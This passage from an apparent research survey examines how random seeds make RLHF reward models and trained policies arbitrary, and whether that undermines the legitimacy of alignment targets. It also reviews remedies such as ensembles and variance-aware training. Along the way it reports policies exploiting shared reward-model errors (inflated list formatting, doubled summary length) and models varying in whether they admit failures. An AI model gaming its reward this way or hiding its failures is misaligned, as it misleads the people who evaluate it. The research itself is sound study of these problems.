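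Training always began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Some models then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a reward model, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to each prompt. The table shows the typical standard deviation across seeds, in percentage points.

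| Training stages | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Then DPO | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Then GRPO | 2.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Then DPO, then GRPO | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Then GRPO, then DPO | 5.6 | 1.8 | 7.6 |

Adding DPO to supervised fine-tuning reduced seed variation in all three language models, possibly because DPO produced very confident answers, which a small change in training is less likely to reverse. GRPO increased the variation about twofold or more for Qwen and nearly threefold for OLMo, but reduced it for Llama. The individual figures are rough because there were only three seeds. They are also based on total scores, so two models with the same score may side with the Democrats on different questions.

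Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, found far larger variation in a behaviour that the reward ignored. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, using a program to check the answers rather than a learned reward model. Across the 20 runs, the share of puzzles solved ranged from 34% to 49%, while the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

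Even with the same seed, changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects only rounding, produced admission rates from 19% to 85%. In eight other tests, the team copied a half-trained model ten times and changed only the answers sampled afterwards. In the most extreme of these, the copies ended with admission rates from 11% to 88%.

In a control experiment, the team included the phrase "Thanks for the question" in the training data without any rule for when to use it, and its frequency later ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Reinforcement learning can thus make a policy's behaviour arbitrary where training does not specify it, even with a fixed reward. In smaller tests, however, Gemma and Phi models did not show such large swings.

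Other seed studies fit this pattern of stable skills and less stable habits:

| Study | What varied across seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) | Success on coding problems, 32-billion-parameter model | Standard deviation of 0.5 points or less |
| *SD-Search* (2026) | Accuracy in answering questions with a search tool | About 1 point on large tests, slightly less after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning |
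| *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) | Harmfulness score of a small Llama model | 0.73 or 0.82 in the most extreme case |
| *Why2Speak* (2026) | A measure of whether reasoning affects behaviour | Changed sign between seeds with one of two rewards |

*Why2Speak* is the most relevant paper on the link between reward models and policies because it compares changing the seed with changing the reward. Results varied more between runs than between the two rewards. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar problem in supervised fine-tuning, where variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote.

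A researcher who trains one policy on reward model A and one on reward model B therefore cannot attribute the difference between the two policies to the reward models. The researcher would have to train several policies on each reward model and subtract the disagreement among policies that share a reward model, as in the nested design for comparing reward models. None of these studies makes that comparison with reward models that differ only in their seed.

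### What weakens or strengthens the effect

The penalty for drift has the best experimental support as a way to reduce variation. Feng and colleagues applied it only to well-formed answers that failed, and the standard deviation of the admission rate across 20 runs fell from 18.9 to 8.9 percentage points. Some of that drop came from slower learning, since unpenalised runs with the same average success on the puzzles had a standard deviation of 13.9 points. The penalty lowered success at this model size, but in a 7-billion-parameter model it reduced the variation by two-thirds and success rose slightly.

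Wen and colleagues found that a moderate penalty also made PPO results easier to predict from a reward model's accuracy. The rank correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 at a penalty strength of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 at 0.10. These figures are noisy, since the main experiment gave 0.61 without a penalty. A penalty also preserves the starting policy's behavior, including any quirks it acquired by chance.

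Differences between reward models can appear under one optimisation method but not another. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, three kinds of reward model gave similar results with best-of-n, but under PPO two of them produced policies that quickly got worse.

Sampling more answers in best-of-n makes a reward model more likely to pick an answer that it overrates, and makes two reward models less likely to pick the same answer. In reinforcement learning, sampling more answers per prompt should make each update less noisy, but it doesn't change how the reward model scores them. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO learns little when most of the sampled answers choose the same option, so the answers also have to differ.

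Later training can erase an early preference or preserve it. Liu and colleagues started with 11 versions of a Llama model whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 99%. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mix brought any of them close to 50%. DPO on a balanced mix left them near their starting points, and for some versions no mix restored balance when training included GRPO. A preference that arose by chance in an early stage could therefore survive several later ones.

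The disagreement can also reach other models. The same team trained smaller language models on the original models' answers to ordinary test questions, such as school mathematics, but not to survey questions. The smaller models picked up part of the original models' political or other group preference. On the survey questions used to train the original models, those with opposed preferences differed by 63 percentage points on average, and the smaller models trained on their answers differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points.

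### What a synthetic "true" preference cannot show

A reward model that stands in for people's true preferences gives every answer a definite score. It cannot represent the 45% of people who would have chosen the other answer, so a policy can get a perfect score by serving the majority and ignoring everyone else. This gold-standard model is also trained in much the same way as the proxy reward models. If they all favour long answers, a policy that learns to write longer answers will appear to have improved.

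*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that the model representing the true preference is generally much larger than the proxies, to imitate human preferences that are too complex for a reward model to capture. Wen and colleagues used models of equal size in their main experiment, which may have made the proxies' task unrealistically easy.

The result also depends on which reward model stands in for the truth. When Wen and colleagues used the model trained on unaltered labels, the true score hardly fell as best-of-n drew more answers. When they used the model trained with 15% of labels flipped, the true score fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy.

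Correct solutions in mathematics avoid these problems, but only because the question of what people prefer does not arise.

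## Whether arbitrariness undermines the legitimacy of an alignment target

An alignment target is legitimate if a developer is entitled to steer a widely used language model by it. Legitimacy is separate from whether the target produces good answers. For example, a company might train an excellent assistant on preferences it had no right to impose.

Buyl and colleagues use "legitimacy" in two senses. The power that annotators and models have over an assistant's behaviour is legitimate in the normative sense if people have good reason to accept it, and in the sociological sense if they do accept it. Philosophical arguments bear mainly on the first sense and surveys on the second.

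### What annotators' choices could justify

A developer might defend a target by pointing out that it comes from human choices. The strength of that defence depends on the annotators' role. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. The last column of the table applies the distinction to arbitrary judgments.

| Role of annotators | What their choices give the developer | If a preference depends on the seed |
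|---|---|---|
| Extension | A guide to what the developer would have chosen | The developer has not really decided the case, and is free to overrule the reward model |
| Evidence | Information about a fact, or about what a community prefers | The evidence does not settle the case |
| Authority | A decision that binds the developer, because the annotators represent the public | The public's representatives did not decide the case |

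All three roles appear in published work. In an example of extension, OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning their model to their own preferences, and they marked down job applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. When Anthropic's researchers collected comparisons the same year, they let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classifies as evidence. An example of authority is "jury learning", a method of building classifiers in which someone specifies which groups of people should determine the result, and in what proportions.

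Coyne recommends matching the annotators' role to the question. Developers may decide an assistant's tone for themselves, so extension suits questions of style. A medicine's dosage is a matter of fact, so annotators' choices are evidence about it. The public should have authority over politically contested questions, such as whether an assistant should take a position on a disputed election or decline to answer.

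The same instability can therefore be trivial or serious, depending on what it affects. If the random seed determines whether an assistant sounds cheerful or neutral, the developer can pick a tone. But if it determines whether the assistant takes a political position, the developer has left to chance a decision that the public arguably should have had a say in.

### Whether a developer owes people a reason

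The most direct objection to arbitrary judgments has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer who shapes the advice that millions of people receive owes them a reason for shaping it one way and not another.
2. A random seed is not a reason to prefer one answer to another.
3. Therefore, when a preference depends on the seed, the developer has not given people the reason it owes them.

The best reply is that picking one of two equally good options over the other needs no reason. A shopper facing two identical tins of soup has a reason to take one, but needs no reason to take the one on the left. Similarly, if a plain recommendation and a list of considerations would be equally useful to the person whose brother wants a loan, the developer has a reason to provide one of them, but needs no reason for choosing that one over the other.

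In a 2022 article about hiring and lending, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman deny that there is any general duty to avoid arbitrary decisions. A rejected borrower's complaint that a lender's model is arbitrary makes most sense if it means that the model serves the lender's own aims badly, since a trained model follows a rule and so is neither unpredictable nor unconstrained. The borrower would then be saying that the lender has a duty to others to pursue its own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no basis for such a duty. Laws that make lenders explain refusals have other purposes, such as exposing racial discrimination and letting borrowers correct false information.

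Creel and Hellman allow for exceptions. An employer who announces its criteria and then decides on some other basis may wrong applicants who relied on those criteria. This matters for AI companies that publish the principles their assistants are supposed to follow. If a company promises careful answers about medicines and a reward model scores careless ones higher because of its random seed, users can complain that the company broke its promise. On Creel and Hellman's view, the wrong would be the broken promise, whether or not its cause was arbitrary.

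The comparison with soup tins also has a limit, because two reward models can be equally accurate overall even when one answer in a particular pair is better than the other. In the church organ example, people agreed on the better answer although the reward models did not, so the developer could not excuse a preference for the muddled instructions as a harmless tie-break.

Breaking a tie also requires knowing that there is one. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) distinguishes arbitrary selection from random selection. Selection is arbitrary if nobody thought about it or even knew there was a choice, and random if somebody deliberately left it to chance, which itself calls for a reason. A developer who trains a single reward model has selected arbitrarily in this sense. To defend that model as the result of a tie-break, the developer would first have to find out where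 equally accurate models disagree and whether people care which answer they get.

An agreed standard for good answers would help with this. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than aim at aggregated preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system, they argue, should help negotiate those standards. Either answer about the loan is acceptable if both meet the standard for a good assistant, but if only one does, a reward model that might prefer the other is faulty.

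Preference pairs alone rarely allow this test. A label shows which answer an annotator liked better, but not whether the other answer was unacceptable or merely less appealing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the related criticism that current methods do not separate judgments about a specific norm from overall preferences.

The objection therefore fails for genuine ties, but it holds when people clearly prefer one answer, the difference matters to them, and the developer never checked whether the reward model's ranking was stable.

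### One arbitrary rule applied everywhere

Creel and Hellman do see a moral problem when the same arbitrary rule applies everywhere. In their example, 1,000 people apply for a job and ten of them are qualified. One classifier wrongly rejects only Juan and another wrongly rejects only Alice, so each is right about 999 applicants. If only one employer uses the classifier that rejects Juan, he can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses it, he can't get a job anywhere.

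They start from the premise that shutting someone out of a large part of an important area of life requires a justification. A single rule used throughout an industry shuts out the same people every time. An arbitrary rule does not even serve the aims of the companies that use it, so they have no justification to offer. The seriousness of the wrong depends on how many opportunities people lose and how important those opportunities are.

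Creel and Hellman emphasise that the harm comes from applying a rule uniformly, because even a rule that serves employers well may not justify excluding someone from every job. By their definition, picking one of the two classifiers is not arbitrary, since both serve the employer's aims. But those aims give the employer no reason to exclude Juan instead of Alice.

Using a single reward model to train a popular assistant produces a similar uniformity. Buyl and colleagues point out that legal precedents build up slowly, case by case, which leaves time to correct them, whereas a deployed model can repeat the same choice in millions of conversations at once. If reward model A makes the assistant more likely to recommend refusing a loan, it does so for everyone who asks.

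The consequences are quite different, though, because a person who asks about the loan gets an answer either way, and can ask for other considerations or try another assistant. The same person also doesn't necessarily get the worse result each time. A poor answer about a loan does not predict a poor answer about baking bread, whereas Juan's rejection by one employer predicts his rejection by the next.

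That changes if the poor answers are concentrated on particular people. Suppose a reward model's seed makes 5% of an assistant's answers worse. If these answers are spread at random, a user who asks 100 questions gets about five of them, and hardly anyone gets more than 15. If they all go to people who write in a dialect that 5% of users speak, every answer those people get is worse. Assuming everyone asks the same number of questions, the average is 5% in both cases, so only a breakdown by user would reveal the problem. Marx and colleagues found such a concentration among defendants when they broke down their results by race, but nobody has published a comparable breakdown for reward models.

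The argument would also apply if many employers used the same assistant to rank job applications. A preference the assistant acquired in training could then exclude the same applicants from many jobs, much as Creel and Hellman describe.

Shared components could also cause uniformity. Ganesh and colleagues link conventional choices, such as using whatever model is popular, to homogenisation, in which different developers' models come to behave alike. Creel and Hellman's argument therefore counts more against a popular base model, whose leanings many companies may inherit, or a released reward model that many developers reuse, than against one company's random seed.

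Variation between companies' models protects borrowers from being rejected everywhere, but it also makes it harder for any one credit bureau to justify its score. Black and colleagues note that lenders who all aim for accuracy may still end up with different models, which gives a rejected borrower another chance. They also cite a study of 500,000 credit files, in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three American credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took these differences as a sign that many of the scores were arbitrary.

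Creel and Hellman's argument would apply to ordinary advice only if influencing millions of people in the same direction is wrong in the same way that excluding the same people everywhere is. One could argue that it is, but their own argument is about lost opportunities.

### Annotators compared with judges

Buyl and colleagues approach legitimacy through the law. General rules do not settle every case, so judges need discretion, and so do annotators who apply principles such as "be helpful". Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, reaches a similar conclusion from hermeneutics, the study of interpretation. A principle such as "avoid harm" leaves open which facts of a case matter and how to weigh harm against other concerns. Adding principles cannot remove the need for judgment, because someone still has to decide which takes priority.

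The argument against current practice then runs as follows:

1. Annotators who decide how principles apply have discretion over how an assistant treats its users.
2. Discretion over other people is legitimate only if those who have it must follow a framework, give reasons and submit to review.
3. Annotators mostly just pick an answer, without recording a reason, and nobody reviews how they weighed the principles.
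4. Therefore, their choices do not give the developer a legitimate target.

Buyl and colleagues support the second premise with legal theory. Ronald Dworkin held that judges' decisions must fit a coherent interpretation of established principles. Joseph Raz connected the rule of law with predictable, non-arbitrary power, and H. L. A. Hart stressed that similar cases should be treated similarly. Buyl and colleagues say that by these standards, alignment resembles a kangaroo court, a sham trial without proper procedure. Their evidence includes how often annotators chose against a consensus of principles.

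The comparison between annotators and judges is strained in one respect, because a judge's ruling binds the parties by itself, while a single label is one of perhaps 100,000 and may have no noticeable effect. In that way an annotator is more like a voter, and democracies do not ask voters for their reasons. The reward model is closer to a judge because it applies the lessons of earlier cases to new ones.

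Reviewers could read every label, find them all reasonable, and still not discover that the reward model's preference on a new pair depends on its random seed. No annotator exercised discretion over that pair. To find such cases, reviewers would have to compare several versions of the reward model trained with different seeds.

Razeghi also notes that an assistant may respond to an unclear request by asking a question, refusing or giving a partial answer, and that a fixed set of preference pairs may contain none of these responses. Razeghi bounds the resulting error with the total variation distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. The failure rate in actual use can differ from the rate on the fixed test by no more than this distance. If the distance is 0.3 and the failure rate is 2% on the test, the rate in actual use could be as high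 as 32%.

### Authority from the procedure

The best reply to the comparison with judges is that it supports the opposite conclusion. Two competent judges may decide a hard case differently, but either ruling would have authority because of the judge's appointment and the court's procedure, even if the law did not dictate a single right answer. A reward model's preference might likewise be legitimate because it came from an authorised procedure, even if another run of the same procedure would have reversed it.

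Coyne explains how annotators could acquire this kind of authority and act as a "mini-legislature" that settles disputes without claiming to have found the correct answer. The annotators must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the developer must agree to treat their decisions as binding. The developer can still choose the questions and the method of counting votes, as long as it does not interfere after that.

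Much current practice does not meet these conditions. OpenAI's screening in 2022 favoured people who agreed with the researchers, so its annotators were not independent. Anthropic chose its annotators mainly for the quality and variety of their conversations, so they were not a representative sample either. Coyne notes that few preference datasets are representative, partly because annotation is expensive.

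A representative panel would have authority only over what it decided. Suppose such a panel compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and ten equally accurate reward models trained on its choices split evenly on a new pair. The panel's choices do not settle which of those two answers is better. Any one of the ten models, if deployed, would prefer one answer, but calling that the panel's preference would be misleading.

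The panel could solve this problem by approving the use of chance in advance. Many courts assign cases to judges at random, and people accept this because it is a known part of the procedure. But a procedure cannot make a step legitimate if nobody in charge knew about it, so to give informed approval, the panel would need to know how often the reward model's preferences depend on chance and what kinds of question are affected.

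Coyne also warns of misattribution, in which a developer's public account of its target does not match how it built the target. A company could present decisions it controlled as those of experts or the public, and so appear less responsible for any harm. The case is slightly different when a preference depends on the random seed, because the company did not consciously choose it either. But the company would still be crediting people with a choice they never made if it told users that "people preferred this kind of answer" when half of its retrained reward models scored the other kind higher.

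Arbitrariness most clearly damages an alignment target's legitimacy when it makes the developer's justification for a preference false. This can happen even if the preference itself is neither wrong nor harmful.

### Why accuracy cannot justify the choice of model

Instead of appealing to annotators' authority, a developer might say that it deployed the most accurate reward model it could train. Black and colleagues argue that this defence relies on the outdated assumption that there is only one most accurate model. If there are several, accuracy is a reason to reject worse models but not to choose one of the best over another. Anyone whom an equally accurate model would have treated better can ask why the developer did not use it, and the developer needs a reason other than accuracy.

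Malik and colleagues built reward models on Llama and Qwen that had almost equal average scores but opposite strengths in safety and mathematics. A developer who picked the Qwen-based model could not defend its lower safety score by citing the average. But the developer could say that its users mainly need help with mathematics, a reason others can examine and dispute.

Arbitrariness may persist even as models improve. Black and colleagues prove that models must converge as they approach the best possible predictor, but only on cases that are more predictable than a coin toss. Preference data include near-ties that do not meet this condition. Real models are also far from the best possible, and the complexity that makes them more accurate can make them more sensitive to small changes in training. Consistent with this, Eisenstein and colleagues' larger reward models were more accurate but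 did not disagree less.

The strongest reply comes from the legal scholar Pauline Kim's argument that nobody is entitled to have a developer use one particular model out of several equally accurate ones, or can complain when it uses another. Kim was defending employers who switch to a less discriminatory model. Some applicants who would have succeeded under the old model fail under the new one, but in Kim's view they never had a right to be judged by the old one.

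Black and colleagues accept this point and add that accuracy does not force a particular prediction on anyone either. If nobody has a claim to the current model, the developer is free to replace it, and critics can fairly ask whether it should. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, which Kim later wrote with Black, Koepke and colleagues, argues that companies should have a duty to search for less discriminatory models in housing, employment and credit. The proposal does not cover chatbots, but the same reasoning applies to them. If another reward model is just as accurate and treats users better, the developer cannot cite accuracy as a reason for not using it.

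Existing law gives this argument only modest support. Black and colleagues read American credit laws as an attempt to limit arbitrary decisions even when a borrower can go to another lender, a point on which they disagree with Creel and Hellman. But as they acknowledge, these laws usually require lenders to explain the individual refusal. A lender has to justify its method only if the method disadvantages a protected group.

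Developers can answer for their choice of model without proving that it is the best possible one. Black and colleagues propose that they write down what they require of a model, including criteria other than accuracy, and why. A lender might require at least 95% accuracy, the use of recent banking data only, and similar rates of correct approval across demographic groups. The record should also state how much time and money the developer had to search for a model, so that outsiders can judge whether it searched hard enough. Several models may still meet all the requirements, but the developer will at least have thought about how they differ.

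A developer's responsibility depends on what it could have changed. Ganesh and colleagues do not count using a pretrained model as intentional if no other was available, even when the developer knows the model's effects. By the same reasoning, developers have less excuse for not knowing how much the fine-tuning seed matters than for not knowing the effect of a pretraining seed they could not change.

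Developers could also abuse the freedom to choose among equally accurate models. A company could train 20 reward models, keep the one that scores praise of its own products highest, and truthfully report that it is as accurate as the rest. Without a record of the other 19 models, outsiders could not tell whether the company had picked that model out of self-interest or got it by chance. Black and colleagues warn that developers could hide intentional discrimination in a similar way.

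This argument applies to reward models better than the others do because it assumes only that the choice between equally accurate models makes a difference people have reason to care about, and that the developer could have discovered this with reasonable effort. It can apply even when no one loses an opportunity or has a right to a particular answer.

### What people think of equally good models that disagree

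Arguments about what people should accept do not show what they do accept. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, surveyed 358 crowdworkers in the United States about models that make decisions about people. Each participant read about one of eight uses:

| | Model grants a benefit | Model imposes a burden |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Access to preventive health care; tumour detection | Job probation; tax audit |
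| Low stakes | Airline seat upgrade; early access to an app | Moving passengers from a full flight; removing fake reviews |

Participants answered four questions about the model on a seven-point scale. Two were about its outcomes, such as whether it would make good decisions, and two were about whether using it was appropriate. The researchers then told them about a second model that agreed with human experts just as often but sometimes disagreed with the first, and asked the same questions again.

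The average rating did not change significantly (p = 0.70), and neither the stakes nor the type of decision significantly affected this result. On a seven-point scale, ratings of the outcomes fell by 0.12 points, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the model rose by 0.13. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, but both changes are tiny, and the researchers found the difference in an exploratory analysis.

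Participants had much stronger views about what to do when the models disagreed. Choosing between pairs of options, they picked a decision by a human expert 79.5% of the times it was offered, and a random choice 27.9% of the time. They also disliked using the first model and ignoring the disagreement, although they preferred that to a random choice. Before seeing any options, most participants in every scenario suggested involving a person.

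Before giving their first ratings, survey participants read that equally good models often make different mistakes. The comparison therefore shows the effect of learning that this problem affects a particular model, not of learning that it exists, so it doesn't establish that people don't mind arbitrary decisions. Meyer and colleagues add that the idea is hard to grasp, that the scenarios were hypothetical, and that participants didn't learn whether the disagreement affected their own case. They expect that people would judge a model less fair if they knew that another equally good model would have decided differently about them.

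The results are even less informative about reward models. All eight scenarios involve a decision with a clear result, such as a tax audit, that people can easily imagine an expert making. A reward model affects users indirectly, by changing which answers an assistant tends to give, and no expert could review every answer. The scenarios also did not cover advice or political neutrality. Participants' dislike of ignoring disagreement between models may still carry over, since a developer ignores it by training one reward model and never checking whether another would agree.

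### Measurements that would change the arguments

Several of the disputed premises are partly empirical, so measurements could strengthen or weaken the arguments that rely on them.

| Argument | Stronger if | Weaker if |
|---|---|---|
| Developers owe people a reason, and a seed is not one | Models flip on high-stakes pairs where people clearly prefer one answer | Nearly all flips are between answers that people find equally good |
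| One arbitrary rule harms the same people everywhere | The same users get worse answers on many subjects, and competing assistants share the fault | Worse answers are spread evenly over users, who can easily go elsewhere |
| Annotators have discretion without review | Many preferences in actual use depend on the seed, and the developer credits them to annotators | A representative panel knew how often this happens and approved the procedure |
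| Accuracy cannot justify the choice of model | Equally accurate models differ on safety or another important quality, and retraining is affordable | The models behave almost identically, or the developer has published good reasons for its choice |

The overall share of arbitrary judgments is the easiest of these facts to measure but one of the least decisive. If the 14% of pairs on which Eisenstein and colleagues' largest reward models disagreed were all near-ties between summaries of Reddit posts, hardly anyone would have grounds for complaint. But a rate of 1% could be serious if the disagreements were over answers about medicines, or if the same small group of users received all the worse answers.

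Unlike the other facts, disclosure changes what the developer can honestly claim without changing any answers. It would correct the false impression that annotators had decided everything and let outsiders question the choice of model, but it would not help a user who keeps getting worse answers. Meyer and colleagues recommend that a model's documentation state what proportion of test cases could receive a conflicting prediction. For a reward model, that figure would be most useful if it covered the policy's own answers and was broken down by subject and user group, and if the developer also reported how many models it had trained and why it kept the one it deployed.

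## Remedies from the fairness literature and their tests on reward models

Researchers have proposed several remedies for equally accurate classifiers that disagree, mostly for use in lending, medical diagnosis or criminal justice. Few have been tried on reward models. Those tests measured whether answers improved or whether the models matched human opinion, but not how often a second run of the same remedy would produce a model that ranks a different answer higher.

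A remedy removes arbitrariness if repeating the whole procedure with new seeds would produce the same preferences. Some remedies instead make the preferences depend on a different arbitrary choice. Others leave the preferences unstable but make the instability harder to see.

### Averaging several reward models

The simplest remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Eisenstein and colleagues, whose seed experiments measured how often reward models disagree, also built ensembles of five. They combined the scores using the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers an answer's score when the models disagree about it. Some ensembles used models from different pretraining runs, while others used models that shared a base model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

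Ensembles with the same pretraining and ensembles with different pretraining both improved best-of-n selection. With the largest reward models, the summaries picked by a single model beat ordinary summaries from the policy on 85.3% of posts on average. Averaging five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. The judge, a still larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, may share the ensembles' biases. A language model that had not seen those comparisons also rated the single models' picks significantly worse than the ensembles' picks, but it rated different pretraining significantly better than same pretraining only on summaries. The method of combining scores mattered little, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

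Ensembles did not prevent errors that all their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50% with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Only about 8% of the preferred and rejected answers in the preference data had that format. Training a summarization model with an ensemble doubled the length of its summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can learn to produce answers very different from the annotated ones, for which every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

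Higher win rates do not show that an ensemble's preferences are stable. To test that, a developer would train two ensembles with no reward model or base model in common and count how often they prefer different answers. Some arithmetic suggests what to expect. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that the gap between two answers' scores varies across retrainings with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Averaging m independent models divides that figure by √m. If the gaps follow a bell curve, two ensembles disagree about a pair this often:

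| Models in each ensemble | Average lead of 0 | Average lead of 0.2 | Average lead of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 27% |
| 5 | 50% | 30% | 3% |
| 25 | 50% | 4% | almost 0% |

Averaging works well on moderate leads, slowly on small ones, and not at all on exact ties.

The figures in the table also hold only if the models are independent of each other. If half of the variance comes from pretraining and an ensemble's members all share a base model, averaging cannot reduce that half. Two such ensembles built on different base models would still disagree 41% of the time about the pair with a lead of 0.2, however many models each contained. A developer who built both ensembles on the same base model would not detect this disagreement.

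Eisenstein and colleagues did not report how often ensembles disagreed with each other. Their five pretraining runs per model size would be enough to compare two ensembles of two models each, with every model from a separate run, but comparing two ensembles of five would require ten runs. The nearest evidence comes from classifiers. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, compared ordinary ensembles of up to 20 neural networks and found that they disagreed with each other on some cases, though fewer than single networks did.

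Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. Weight averaging avoids this because it averages the models' weights instead of their scores, which produces a single network. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the method has been studied only on reward models with the same pretraining. The reason is practical, since two separately pretrained networks may store the same feature in different places, and averaging their weights can destroy it. Weight averaging can therefore reduce the influence of the fine-tuning seed but not that of the pretraining seed.

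Averaging the scores of an ensemble of reward models removes arbitrariness on pairs where most retrained models score the same response higher. On near-ties, averaging mainly hides the arbitrariness, because the developer sees one definite score that another ensemble might contradict.

### Abstaining when the models split

An ensemble can also decline to answer. In a selective ensemble, the models vote on each case, and the ensemble returns the majority's choice only if the majority passes a two-sided binomial test. It passes if a majority at least that large would occur no more than 5% of the time when all possible retrainings were evenly split between the two leading labels.

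Five models can never pass this test, even if they all agree, because five tosses of a fair coin all land the same way 6.25% of the time, which is above the test's 5% threshold. Black and colleagues report that ensembles of five abstained on every case. With ten models, at least nine have to agree, and with twenty, at least fifteen. Black and colleagues prove that, on any case, an ensemble has at most a 5% chance of returning a different choice from the one most retrainings would make, so two ensembles give conflicting answers at most 10% of the time.

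The results were much better than this guarantee. On seven datasets covering credit, medicine and images of clothing, single networks that differed only in their seed disagreed on 3.7% to 57% of test cases. Selective ensembles of ten or more never gave conflicting answers. On six of the datasets, ensembles of ten abstained on 2.6% to 5.9% of cases, and ensembles of twenty on 1.4% to 3.6%. On the seventh, a set of German credit records with only 800 training examples, ensembles of ten abstained on 29% and ensembles of twenty on 17%.

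Reward models would probably abstain more often. Among Eisenstein and colleagues' largest summary models, two with the same pretraining disagreed on 14.1% of answer pairs. A selective ensemble of ten models with that disagreement rate would abstain on between about 17% of pairs, if every pair is slightly unstable, and about 29%, if the instability is concentrated in about a third of them.

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter rule on medical images, under which an ensemble gives an answer only when all its members agree. They trained 1,500 neural networks in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, the share of images on which the 50 models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one group that classified blood cells to 50% for one that classified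 breast ultrasounds. They then applied the rule to ensembles of two, five or ten models.

These ensembles usually agreed with each other more often than single models did, but for two of the four network designs, agreement on breast ultrasounds fell at some or all ensemble sizes. The ensembles answered fewer cases than single models but were right more often when they answered. They still gave some wrong diagnoses on chest X-rays because all of their members made the same mistakes.

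Under a unanimity rule, adding models makes abstention more common. If 5% of retrained models disagree with the rest on a case, ten models fail to agree 40% of the time and twenty fail 64% of the time. Under the binomial test, ten models abstain about 9% of the time and twenty almost never do, because more votes make a clear majority easier to detect. Lockfisch and colleagues themselves suggest that such a test may work better in practice.

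They also tested larger networks, which disagreed less only when they were also more accurate. On retinal scans, a larger network raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1% and increased the share of images on which all 50 models agreed by 9.9 percentage points. On X-rays, it changed neither by much. Eisenstein and colleagues' larger reward models were more accurate than smaller ones but did not disagree less, so the medical result may not carry over to preferences, where human disagreement limits how accurate a model can be.

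Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every answer the policy samples, so a reward model can't set aside doubtful cases the way a hospital can pass a doubtful scan to a doctor. One option is to give both answers in a disputed pair the same reward. The policy then keeps roughly its original odds between them, so the outcome depends on the starting policy, which has its own quirks due to chance. Another option is to send disputed pairs to annotators between rounds of training. Their labels could remove the arbitrariness in cases like the church organ, but not where people also disagree.

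### Training cautiously where scores are uncertain

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* proposes a gentler form of caution. Instead of ignoring disputed scores, the method makes the policy respond less strongly to them. Training maximises

Σᵢ [rᵢ − σᵢ² log(π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ))]

where rᵢ is the ensemble's mean score for answer yᵢ to prompt xᵢ, σᵢ² is the variance of the models' scores for it, π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the starting policy. The logarithm measures how much more likely the answer has become. In ordinary training every answer has the same penalty strength. Here it grows with the reward models' disagreement.

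If two answers have the same variance, that variance replaces β in the earlier formula for the best policy. With reward model A's 0.7-point lead and even starting odds, the best policy recommends refusing the loan 94% of the time if the variance is 0.25, but only 54% of the time if the variance is 4.

The researchers trained 80 policies with the method and 80 without it for each combination of language model and reward source. In one combination, the small language model GPT-2 learned from the ensemble of ten output layers described in the section on retraining. A larger reward model stood in for people's true preferences.

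| GPT-2 trained with the ensemble | Ordinary training | Variance-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance of true reward across policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Policies worse than the starting policy | 29% | 5% |

The difference between the means was not statistically significant. In six other combinations, a large language model gave each answer a range of plausible scores, and the variance came from the width of that range. The share of policies that were worse than the starting policy fell in all six, by between 5 and 29 percentage points. These runs provide weaker evidence about arbitrary reward models, because the ranges were meant to represent disagreement among people.

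Part of the benefit may come from the penalty being stronger overall. The ten output layers' scores had a mean variance above 4 on the benchmark the researchers used. If the variance was similar on GPT-2's answers, the new penalty was on average about four times as strong as the ordinary one. A uniform penalty of that strength might also have made the policies more alike, so the comparison needs one as a control.

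The variance also has two weaknesses as a signal. It includes differences in the constant C(x), which do not affect any preference, so the method can constrain the policy unnecessarily. And it is low wherever the reward models share an error. If all ten overrate lists, the penalty on lists is weak, and the policy can produce more of them.

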